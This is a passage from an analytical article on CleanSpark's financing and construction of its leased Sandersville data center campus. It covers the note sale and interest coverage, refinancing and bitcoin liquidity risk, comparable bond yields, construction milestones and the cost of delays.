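CleanSpark also increased the sale overnight, from $2.227 billion to $2.276 billion. The discount used up $34 million of the extra $49 million. The remaining $15 million could have gone toward higher interest payments than CleanSpark had planned.

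### Why CleanSpark wanted to borrow so much

Vecchiarelli told analysts that a higher loan-to-cost ratio raises the return to shareholders because they put less of their own money into the project. Under the estimate above, CleanSpark would contribute about $203 million of the $2.48 billion total cost. In the first full year, rent of $246 million minus interest of $179 million would leave $67 million, or 33% of CleanSpark's contribution. If CleanSpark paid the whole cost itself, it would earn 10%.

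Borrowing also magnifies losses. If the whole campus opened three months late, CleanSpark would go without about $61 million of rent and still owe the interest, which would wipe out nearly all of that $67 million.

### Whether the rent covers the interest

At 7.875%, the interest on $2.276 billion is about $179 million a year, or $490,000 a day. Lenders compare this with income using the interest cover, which is income divided by interest. A cover of 1.0 means the income is just enough to pay the interest.

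| Period | Rent a year | Interest cover |
|---|---|---|
| First 12 months, with four halls opening in stages | $92 million | 0.5 |
| Whole campus open, at the first year's rent | $246 million | 1.4 |
| Whole campus open, at the fifth year's rent | $276 million | 1.5 |
| 20-year average | $330 million | 1.8 |

Cover on these notes will realistically be 1.4 to 1.5 once the campus is open. It will reach 1.8 only if CleanSpark repays part of the notes early, because the rent won't reach $330 million a year until around 2038, about seven years after the notes fall due.

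That is a fairly thin margin for most businesses, but the triple-net lease makes it safer. A hotel owner with the same cover could lose a third of their income in a bad year. CleanSpark's rent is fixed in advance, and the tenant pays the running costs. On the August call, Schultz said lenders would see no volatile operating costs between the rent and the debt payments.

The first row is the weak point because, until enough halls are open, the interest has to come from the borrowed reserve or from CleanSpark. Under the assumed schedule, three of the four halls would have to be open to cover the interest, since three halls bring in about $184 million a year at the starting rent.

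### Repaying $2.276 billion in 2031

If the first hall opens at the end of 2027, the tenant will have paid rent for less than four years when the notes fall due, with about 16 years left on the lease. Over that period, the rent would exceed the interest by about $90 million if the campus opened in stages, or by $290 million if it opened all at once. Even if CleanSpark saved all of this money, it could repay at most 13% of the debt. The rest will have to come from a new loan, a sale of the campus or CleanSpark's other assets.

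A new loan is the most likely choice, and the remaining lease should support one. At that point, the 16 years of rent left would be worth about $2.9 billion at a discount rate of 8% and almost $2.6 billion at 10%, both more than the debt.

The interest rate in 2031 will decide how much of the rent CleanSpark gets to keep. Suppose it borrows the full $2.276 billion again and repays it in equal yearly payments over the rest of the lease:

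| Interest rate on the new loan | Yearly payment | Left from the fifth year's rent of $276 million |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | $225 million | $51 million |
| 8% | $257 million | $19 million |
| 10% | $291 million | −$15 million |

Even the last case would not rule out a new loan, because the rent rises and CleanSpark could ask for loan payments that start lower and rise too. But that case would leave very little for shareholders for several years.

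CleanSpark could also gain from refinancing. By 2031 the building should be finished and have a paying tenant, making a loan much safer than it was in 2026. If the new rate were 6%, with no repayments of principal, the interest bill would fall by about $43 million a year. CleanSpark may be able to refinance sooner, since issuers of five-year high-yield notes can usually repay them after about two years for a fee.

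CleanSpark is borrowing for five years against a 20-year lease, so it will have to find new lenders when the debt comes due. That could be difficult if a delay runs into 2031 or if bond investors are unwilling to lend to risky borrowers that year.

Two of the parent company's own debts fall due around the same time. CleanSpark issued $650 million of convertible notes due in 2030 and, according to the company, another $1.15 billion due in February 2032. Lenders can exchange the notes for shares, and will if the share price is high enough. Otherwise, they will want cash. Neither issue pays regular interest, so they cost CleanSpark little for now. But unless CleanSpark has bought some notes back, it and its subsidiary face up to $4.1 billion of repayments between 2030 and early 2032.

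### Why a strong tenant does not give the bonds its rating

A tenant rated AA− will very probably pay the rent it owes, but the tenant owes no rent on a hall until CleanSpark hands it over. During construction, the noteholders depend on CleanSpark and its contractor, and CleanSpark has never finished a data center for a tenant. If CleanSpark misses its milestones by too much, the tenant may be able to cancel the lease, which would leave the noteholders with a claim on an unfinished building.

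A rating agency looks at every way in which the money could fail to arrive. Besides the construction, it considers:

- whether the tenant can end the lease or reduce the rent;
- how far income could fall before it no longer covered the interest;
- whether the borrower can refinance when the notes fall due;
- what the building would be worth to another tenant.

A tenant with very strong finances removes only the risk that the tenant runs out of money. Lenders still face the risk that the project won't be completed, which Fitch cited when it rated Cipher's project bonds BB−, three steps below investment grade.

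A tenant with weak credit can lead to the same rating. In September 2026, S&P gave a BB− rating to $1.1 billion of notes for a data center near Richmond, Virginia, that the AI cloud company CoreWeave had leased in full, according to 赵's *AI算力融资正被重新定价* on the Chinese site Wallstreetcn. S&P said a key risk was the project's dependence on a single tenant rated below investment grade.

Bonds that fund construction can still be rated investment grade. In June, Hut 8 (2026) closed a $4.25 billion sale of investment-grade notes for its Beacon Point project in Texas, a month after it signed the first lease there. Hut 8 describes its tenant in the same terms CleanSpark uses for its own, so the difference in rating must come from the details of the deal. For example, a tenant can agree to start paying on a fixed date whether or not the building is ready, or a contractor with a good credit rating can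 guarantee completion.

Hut 8's Beacon Point lease supported an investment-grade bond even though it is five years shorter than CleanSpark's. This weakens one of CleanSpark's arguments for its own lease, which Schultz said the company had designed to make financing straightforward, with a long term, a triple-net structure and a highly rated tenant.

### How the interest rate compares with other projects

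The table lists bonds that other companies sold for data centers with a known tenant, in the three months up to CleanSpark's sale or shortly after it.

| Borrower | Month in 2026 | Amount | Tenant | Yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cipher | June | $810 million | Amazon | 6.25% |
| Applied Digital | June | $1.59 billion | CoreWeave | 7% |
| CleanSpark | September | $2.276 billion | Meta (reported) | 8.25% |
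| Blue Owl affiliate, Richmond | September | $1.1 billion | CoreWeave | 9.25% |

The figures for Cipher come from *Cipher Digital raises $810 million in junk bonds* (Stanciuc, 2026), and the figures for Applied Digital, a data center developer, come from *CoreWeave borrowing costs drop from 10% to 7% in six months* (Stan, 2026).

CleanSpark's interest rate is two percentage points higher than Cipher's, although each project's tenant is one of the world's largest technology companies. On $2.276 billion of debt, that difference adds about $46 million a year in interest.

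Most of the gap seems to come from a rise in yields across the market. Yields on the two CoreWeave projects rose by 2.25 points between June and September, slightly more than the gap between Cipher and CleanSpark. In both months, the project with the stronger tenant had the lower yield, by 0.75 points in June and one point in September. Four bonds are a small sample, and they differ in size and the landlord's experience, but they give little reason to think that investors singled out CleanSpark.

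These yields can also fall quickly. Applied Digital paid 10% in November 2025 and 7% seven months later. In December 2025, a joint venture between TeraWulf and Fluidstack sold $1.3 billion of notes with a 7.25% coupon, according to Paul, Weiss' *TeraWulf Joint Venture Completes $1.3 Billion Senior Secured Notes Offering* (2025). CleanSpark borrowed when yields were high, though they had been higher within the past year.

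The borrowing cost was still high for this type of bond. According to 赵's report, the Richmond notes yielded about 2.7 percentage points more than the average bond with the same rating, which puts that average near 6.55%. If CleanSpark's notes are also rated BB−, investors asked for about 1.7 points more than that average.

### Strong demand and large concessions

News reports disagree about how well the sale went. The Chinese news item, citing unnamed people, put the orders at about $10 billion, more than four times the amount on offer. The Information reported that CleanSpark had to offer investors "big concessions" and treated the deal as a sign that lower-rated borrowers were having trouble.

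Investors place more orders when the yield is attractive, so a long order book shows that the final terms were generous enough, and perhaps more generous than necessary. In August, Vecchiarelli had cited a $25 billion bond sale by Google's parent company, Alphabet, as evidence of robust demand. That sale also drew orders for more than four times the amount on offer. But Alphabet is one of the safest corporate borrowers in the world, so demand for its bonds was a poor guide to what CleanSpark would have to pay.

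He had also warned that yields had been rising relative to government bonds for several months, before a slight recovery in the week of the call. Schultz was more optimistic and called the financing rates "favorable" because of the tenant's credit rating. A rate of 8.25% is hard to call favorable, except in comparison with the Richmond notes.

CleanSpark was probably still right to accept the price. Waiting for a cheaper loan could have delayed construction, and a year's delay would postpone about $246 million of rent to save perhaps $46 million of interest. CleanSpark could also have missed the lease's financing milestone by waiting.

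The next test of the market is TeraWulf's bond for its data center projects in Kentucky. TeraWulf was preparing to raise about $5 billion in early December, according to The News International's *AI data center developer TeraWulf announces high-yield debt sale* (2026), which cites the Financial Times. The bond's yield will provide a more recent figure to compare with CleanSpark's 8.25%.

### CleanSpark's own share of the cost

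In its August 6 results, CleanSpark (2026) reported that the "anticipated equity portion" of the project, meaning the part of the cost that CleanSpark itself expects to pay, was fully funded. That part could grow if construction costs more than expected.

CleanSpark gave no amount on the August call. At a loan-to-cost of 90%, its share of the construction budget would be $175 million to $210 million. The 122 acres, the site preparation and the equipment that CleanSpark had already paid for probably count toward that share, since lenders usually want the owner's money to go in first. Vecchiarelli promised not to sell shares or convertible notes to pay for Sandersville.

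To pay for anything beyond that, CleanSpark has its mining income, its cash and its bitcoin.

Mining brings in too little to help much. In the quarter that ended in June, CleanSpark had revenue of $138 million and a gross margin of 38%. Its adjusted EBITDA, a measure of profit before interest, tax and depreciation, was minus $113 million. Vecchiarelli put it at plus $20 million excluding the fall in the value of the company's bitcoin. Four quarters at that level would total $80 million, less than half of a year's interest on the notes. CleanSpark was already selling most of the bitcoin it mined to pay its operating costs.

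CleanSpark also earns money by selling covered calls, contracts that let someone else buy part of its bitcoin at a fixed price. It keeps the fee and gives up any gain above that price. The calls brought in $25.8 million in the first nine months of the fiscal year.

Most of CleanSpark's $987 million net loss for fiscal 2026 was the non-cash fall in the value of its bitcoin. The company ended the year with liquidity of $1.3 billion, CFi.CN reported, up from $917 million at the end of June. But $1.1 billion of the $1.3 billion was bitcoin, so a fall in bitcoin's price also reduces how much CleanSpark can spend.

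### What a lower bitcoin price does to the safety margin

CleanSpark's 13,530 bitcoin were worth about $81,300 each at the end of September. By late November, the price on CoinLab was $57,360, which made the same coins worth $776 million. In about two months, CleanSpark had lost some $324 million of its safety margin, more than its estimated share of the Sandersville project.

CleanSpark can also borrow against its bitcoin instead of selling it, and had $400 million of this credit unused at the end of June. According to TheEnergyMag's *CleanSpark Taps Two Prime for $100M Bitcoin-Backed Loan at ~7.7% Interest* (2025), for example, the company agreed to a one-year, $100 million credit line with Two Prime in September 2025. CleanSpark had to pledge bitcoin worth 160% of what it borrowed. If the pledged bitcoin lost 40% of its value within 12 hours, Two Prime could demand repayment or more collateral.

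The table applies the 160% rule to all of CleanSpark's bitcoin and shows how many coins the company would have to sell to pay for a 10% overrun on a $2.1 billion budget.

| Bitcoin price | Value of 13,530 bitcoin | Most it could borrow against them | Coins sold to pay for a $210 million overrun |
|---|---|---|---|
| $81,300 (end of September) | $1,100 million | $688 million | 2,580 |
| $57,360 (late November) | $776 million | $485 million | 3,660 |
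| $30,000 (hypothetical) | $406 million | $254 million | 7,000 |

CleanSpark could therefore pay for a 10% overrun at any of these prices, though at the last one it would have to sell more than half of its bitcoin. For a 25% overrun, or $525 million, it would have to sell about two-thirds of its bitcoin at the November price. At $30,000, even selling all of it would not cover the overrun.

CleanSpark must pledge bitcoin to draw its unused credit, so the two can't be added together as sources of money. To draw $400 million under the 160% rule, it would have to pledge $640 million of bitcoin, or more than 80% of its coins at the November price, and it could not then sell those coins to pay for something else. TheEnergyMag's *CleanSpark Secures $6.6 Billion Lease and Reports Third Quarter 2026 Financials* (2026) values the company's bitcoin at $814.9 million at the end of June. Adding about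 $200 million in cash gives a total roughly $100 million higher than the liquidity CleanSpark reported for the same day. Bitcoin that it had already pledged may explain the difference.

If the bitcoin price fell, CleanSpark's coins would be worth less, its mines would earn less, and lenders would lend less against the same collateral. The costs at Sandersville depend on contractors and equipment suppliers, not directly on bitcoin. But after a fall in the price, a construction problem that CleanSpark could otherwise easily pay for might force it to sell shares, despite Vecchiarelli's promise.

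CleanSpark has other plans for the same money. In August, Vecchiarelli called the bitcoin "dry powder" for buying more sites, and the Texas sites will need equity too if CleanSpark finds a tenant. An outsider can therefore judge how well CleanSpark could absorb an overrun at Sandersville from three numbers in each quarterly report: its cash, how many bitcoin it holds and how many of those it has pledged.

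## Building the data halls and moving the power from mining

CleanSpark expects to hand over the first data hall in the fourth quarter of 2027, between 14 and 18 months after it signed the lease. By then it has to put up a building, install the power and cooling equipment, run a line from the substation and test everything together. It also has to free up electricity that a bitcoin mine is using.

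### The schedule and the latest news on each step

The dates in the last column are rough estimates based on typical construction times, counted back from a December 2027 handover. They are not CleanSpark's plan.

| Step | Latest news | Needed by |
|---|---|---|
| Clearing and leveling the site | Under way in May 2026 | Late 2026 |
| Ordering equipment with long delivery times | Done by August 6, 2026, for the first hall at least | Mid-2026 |
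| Foundations and shell | Construction under way in November 2026, no details | Spring 2027 |
| Power line from the substation | Help with land rights, no news of construction | September 2027 |
| Installing electrical and cooling systems | No news yet | September 2027 |
| Testing | Not due yet | December 2027 |
| Handover of the first hall | Expected in the fourth quarter of 2027 | December 2027 |
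| Handover of the remaining halls | No date on the August call | Unknown |

CleanSpark began work on the site before it had a tenant. In May, Vecchiarelli told analysts that the work was limited to clearing trees and moving dirt, and cost "millions, not tens of millions of dollars", according to Barchart. The company wanted a signed lease before it committed large sums, so most of the construction had to wait until after July 14.

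Reports since then have been positive but vague. In an operational update on September 8, CleanSpark (2026) quoted Schultz as saying that the company was making "strong construction progress". CFi.CN's summary of the November results confirms that construction has begun and gives the same date for the first hall as in July. Neither mentions a finished foundation, a steel frame or a percentage of completion, so the project could be two months behind schedule and still fit both descriptions.

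The later halls are harder to date. Davis Polk writes that deliveries "begin" in the fourth quarter of 2027, which implies more than one. On the August call, Schultz spoke of moving the miners out of Sandersville "in a couple of years", which would be around mid-2028. If he meant that literally, the last hall will open before mid-2029, the end date in the earlier example of four halls at six-month intervals. To finish all the halls in the first quarter of 2028, the contractor would have to equip and test several at the same time.

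### What "ordered and prepaid" covers

Long-lead equipment takes so long to arrive that the buyer has to order it before the building exists. In a data center, this is mainly transformers, switchgear (the breakers and switches that route power and cut off faults), backup generators and chillers. US buyers have often waited more than two years for the largest transformers. CleanSpark avoids some of that wait because its substation already has them, but it still needs many smaller ones for the new building.

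CleanSpark (2026) said in its August 6 results release that it had "ordered and pre-paid all long-lead items to meet Sandersville RFS date". RFS means ready for service, and the company has given such a date only for the first hall, so the order may not include everything for the full 175 MW.

CleanSpark also probably did not pay in full for the whole campus's equipment. Mechanical and electrical equipment is usually the largest part of a data center's cost. Even a third of the $1.75 billion low estimate would be about $580 million, and CleanSpark had $203 million in cash at the end of June. Unless it borrowed heavily in July, it probably paid deposits or paid only for the first hall.

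A deposit normally reserves a place in the manufacturer's production schedule, but it doesn't guarantee that the equipment will arrive on time, and CleanSpark could lose some of the money if the manufacturer failed. News that the equipment has reached Sandersville will be more informative than news of a deposit.

### Building on empty land

On the separate parcel, the contractor can dig, pour concrete and bring in cranes without working around live mining equipment, and CleanSpark can design the halls around the tenant's requirements from the start. To refit the existing mine, CleanSpark would have had to shut down at least part of it before construction and lose more than a year of income from that part.

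This choice requires a new power line between the two sites. The line may have to cross other people's land, and CleanSpark would need easements, or rights to use a strip of that land. Schultz said on the August call that the community had offered to help with the easements and the "powered pathway", according to StatementDog's transcript. He did not say whether CleanSpark had obtained all of them. A single missing easement could delay the line, and CleanSpark earns no rent from a finished hall without power.

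### The tenant's preferred contractor

The tenant introduced CleanSpark to the firm managing the project. Schultz described it as an engineering, procurement and construction management (EPCM) firm and general contractor that also makes many of the mechanical, electrical, plumbing and cooling components. He did not name the firm on the August call.

The firm has worked for this tenant before, so it should already know the tenant's technical standards. That saves time on drawings and approvals and makes the tenant less likely to reject something at the final inspection. The firm also gives CleanSpark experience it doesn't have in-house.

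CleanSpark also becomes dependent on one contractor for both the construction and much of the equipment. A dispute with the contractor could affect both, whereas with separate suppliers CleanSpark could replace a late manufacturer and keep its builder. The contractor also has an incentive to recommend its own products, and CleanSpark may find it hard to object because the tenant prefers this contractor. If the tenant is also using the contractor elsewhere, those projects could compete with Sandersville for the contractor's factory capacity.

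CleanSpark's description of the firm leaves open who pays if the work runs late. Under a typical EPCM contract, a firm manages purchasing and the trade contractors for the owner, who bears most of the risk of higher costs. Under a fixed-price contract, the contractor promises a price and a completion date, and pays for at least some overruns and delays. Schultz also called the firm a "design builder", a term more common for contractors that make such promises.

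### Components from a factory

Schultz said the contractor would shift construction "out of the field and into the factory". A manufacturer can, for example, mount switchgear, batteries and controls on a steel frame, wire them together and ship the unit to Sandersville, where workers set it in place and connect it.

Assembling the electrical units in a factory saves time mainly because the work can happen while the crew in Sandersville is still pouring concrete. The project also needs fewer electricians on site, which helps in a small city that would have to attract many of them from elsewhere. Factory workers can also find faults before shipping, when they are easier to fix.

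The drawback is that CleanSpark and the tenant have to settle the design early, because changing twenty finished units is a bigger job than moving a cable on site. A design fault is also likely to be in every unit, and large units have to arrive in the right order because one missing unit can block the next. Factory work helps most when a contractor repeats a design it has already built for the same customer, which seems to be the plan here.

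### How the testing works

The manufacturer tests each unit at the factory before shipping it. At the site, technicians inspect the installation, start each machine, check each system on its own, and then test all the systems together.

For that last test, they bring in load banks, large electric heaters that take the place of the computers. With the heaters at full power, they cut the grid supply to see whether the batteries carry the load until the generators start. They also switch off individual pumps and chillers to check that the hall stays cool. If something fails, they find the cause, fix it and repeat the test, which can take days if a setting needs correcting or months if the manufacturer has to replace a part.

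These tests use as much electricity as a full data hall, so CleanSpark has to free up power from the mine some weeks before the tenant pays any rent.

### Why the mine and the data center can't share the supply at full load

Running the mine and the finished data center together at full load would take 496 MW, twice what the site can draw.

CleanSpark could move the power from mining gradually if the halls open one at a time. The table again assumes four equal halls, since CleanSpark hasn't published their number or size.

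| Halls open | Most the data center can draw | Left for the mine |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 MW | 248 MW |
| 1 | 62 MW | 186 MW |
| 2 | 124 MW | 124 MW |
| 3 | 186 MW | 62 MW |
| 4 | 248 MW | 0 MW |

The mine could often use more than this, because the tenant will need time to install its computers and will rarely run everything at once. Barchart reported that in May, Schultz suggested using mining to absorb power that a data center doesn't need at the moment. The mine could stop whenever the data center needed more.

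To do this at Sandersville, CleanSpark would need:

- separate breakers at the substation, so that it can disconnect part of the mine without cutting power to the data center;
- separate meters, because the tenant presumably pays for the data center's electricity and CleanSpark for the mine's;
- an automatic control that reduces mining before the combined load reaches 248 MW;
- the tenant's permission.

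CleanSpark has not said whether it will move the power from mining in stages. On the August call, Schultz said that mining would continue "until the day of cutover", which sounds like it would all move at once. That would be simpler and remove any risk of a mining fault affecting the tenant. But if the mine closed when the first of four halls opened, up to 186 MW would stand idle until the next hall was ready.

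Sandersville's mining income is modest. The site's 248 MW is about 31% of the 808 MW that CleanSpark's mines have used at their peak. If it earned the same share of the company's mining revenue in the June quarter, it brought in about $42 million. After power and other direct costs, that left $16 million, or a little over $5 million a month. At those margins, leaving three-quarters of the power supply idle would cost CleanSpark about $4 million a month, while rent for the full campus would start at about $20.5 million a month.

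### Where the mining machines go

Schultz said that CleanSpark would reuse the pods and mining machines at future sites where power is interruptible or available before a data center is ready. Vecchiarelli said in May that the company had put about $200 million into Sandersville, including the machines. CleanSpark will lose part of that investment because it cannot move the foundations or much of the wiring.

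CleanSpark could move the Sandersville miners to Texas. CFi.CN reported that the power facilities at Sealy and Brazoria should come into service in stages between mid-2027 and 2028, about when the miners have to leave Sandersville. In September, CleanSpark also reported that ERCOT had conditionally classified 585 MW of its planned load as needing no further study. But the company hopes to lease out those sites too, and has not announced that the Sandersville machines will go there.

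Some of CleanSpark's existing mines may also have room for more machines. In August 2026, the company's machines averaged 38.3 exahashes per second (EH/s), a measure of mining speed, compared with a peak of 50 EH/s. But part of that gap may come from switching machines off when power is expensive, which doesn't leave space for new ones.

The monthly updates should show when the switch from mining begins. Closing a quarter of the Sandersville mine, or 62 MW, would remove about 3.9 EH/s at the efficiency CleanSpark reports. That would lower the company's average mining speed by about 10% unless the machines moved elsewhere right away. The number of machines is a less reliable sign. It fell from 230,507 at the end of July, according to the update CleanSpark (2026) published on August 5, to 201,269 a month later, but average mining speed fell by less than 1%. Most of the 29,000 machines no longer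 counted had probably been idle already, and it was far too early for the data center to need their power.

### How projects like this fall behind

Core Scientific, another bitcoin miner, fell behind schedule in 2025 on a similar project, a data center it was developing for CoreWeave in Denton, Texas. In November 2025, CoreWeave lowered the top of its revenue forecast for the year by $200 million, to $5.15 billion, because a developer was behind schedule. The Wall Street Journal later reported that rain and wind had delayed concrete pouring at Denton by about 60 days, and that design changes had caused further delays.

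Many people learned of the Denton delay because it was large enough to affect the tenant's forecast. Sandersville is unlikely to produce such a warning. A technology company of Meta's size, if the reports about the tenant are right, would hardly change its forecast because of one late campus. An outsider has to look for earlier signs:

| Cause of delay | What it holds up | Early sign |
|---|---|---|
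| Bad weather or design changes | Foundations and shell | Satellite images still show bare ground in spring 2027 |
| Late transformers or switchgear | Power inside the hall | Aerial photos from mid-2027 show empty equipment pads |
| Late generators, or no permit to run them | Backup power and final tests | No air-quality permit on file with the state by early 2027 |
| Too few electricians | Installation | The contractor keeps advertising the same local jobs |
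| Late power line | Full-load tests | The city council is still discussing easements in mid-2027 |
| Failed tests | Handover | CleanSpark replaces "fourth quarter" with a vaguer date |

None of these signs is conclusive. A contractor may advertise for electricians because the project is growing, and a company may change its wording for no particular reason. Two or three signs together would be more worrying.

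Free satellite images are probably the best independent check on the first half of construction. Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites pass over the same place about every five days. Their images show details down to about 10 meters, enough to see cleared land and large roofs but not individual transformers. Once the roof is on, the images become much less useful because the remaining work is mostly indoors.

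CleanSpark's spending is a better check at that stage. To finish the whole campus by the end of 2027, it would have to spend an average of $350 million to $420 million a quarter from October 2026. Construction spending usually starts slowly, so a low figure for the last quarter of 2026 would be normal. Spending well under half the budget by the end of June 2027 would suggest either that the project is late or that CleanSpark plans to deliver most of the halls well after the first. The spending should appear in the quarterly reports as growth in construction in progress, the accounting entry for unfinished buildings and equipment.

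### What a six-month delay would cost

If the whole campus were due to open on one day and opened six months late, CleanSpark would miss $123 million in rent, based on the estimated first-year rent of $246 million. It would still owe about $90 million in interest for those six months on the notes it sold in September, which carry about $179 million in interest a year.

| Six months after the planned opening | On time | Late |
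|---|---|---|
| Rent | $123 million | $0 |
| Interest | $90 million | $90 million |
| Left after interest | $33 million | −$90 million |

The delay makes CleanSpark $123 million worse off, not $213 million, because it would have owed the $90 million in interest anyway. But it has to find that $90 million somewhere else. Unless the project still has money in reserve for interest, the payments would use almost half of the $200 million in cash the company held at the end of September.

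The mine could keep running in the meantime. Based on the June quarter's results, six months of mining at Sandersville would bring in about $32 million after direct costs. With the same output and costs, that would fall to about $15 million at the late-November bitcoin price of $57,360. CleanSpark would need to keep some of the power free for testing, and might have earned part of this money at another site.

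Starting the 20-year term at the actual handover would offset little of the loss from a delay. At a discount rate of 8%, moving all the payments back six months lowers their present value by about $114 million, nearly as much as the missed rent.

With four equal halls, a six-month delay to the first alone would cost about $31 million in rent. If the same problem delayed all four by six months, the total would again be $123 million, spread over a longer period.

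These figures don't include the cost of keeping the contractor on site longer, or any rent reduction under the lease. A reduction of one day's rent for each day of delay would cost another $123 million.
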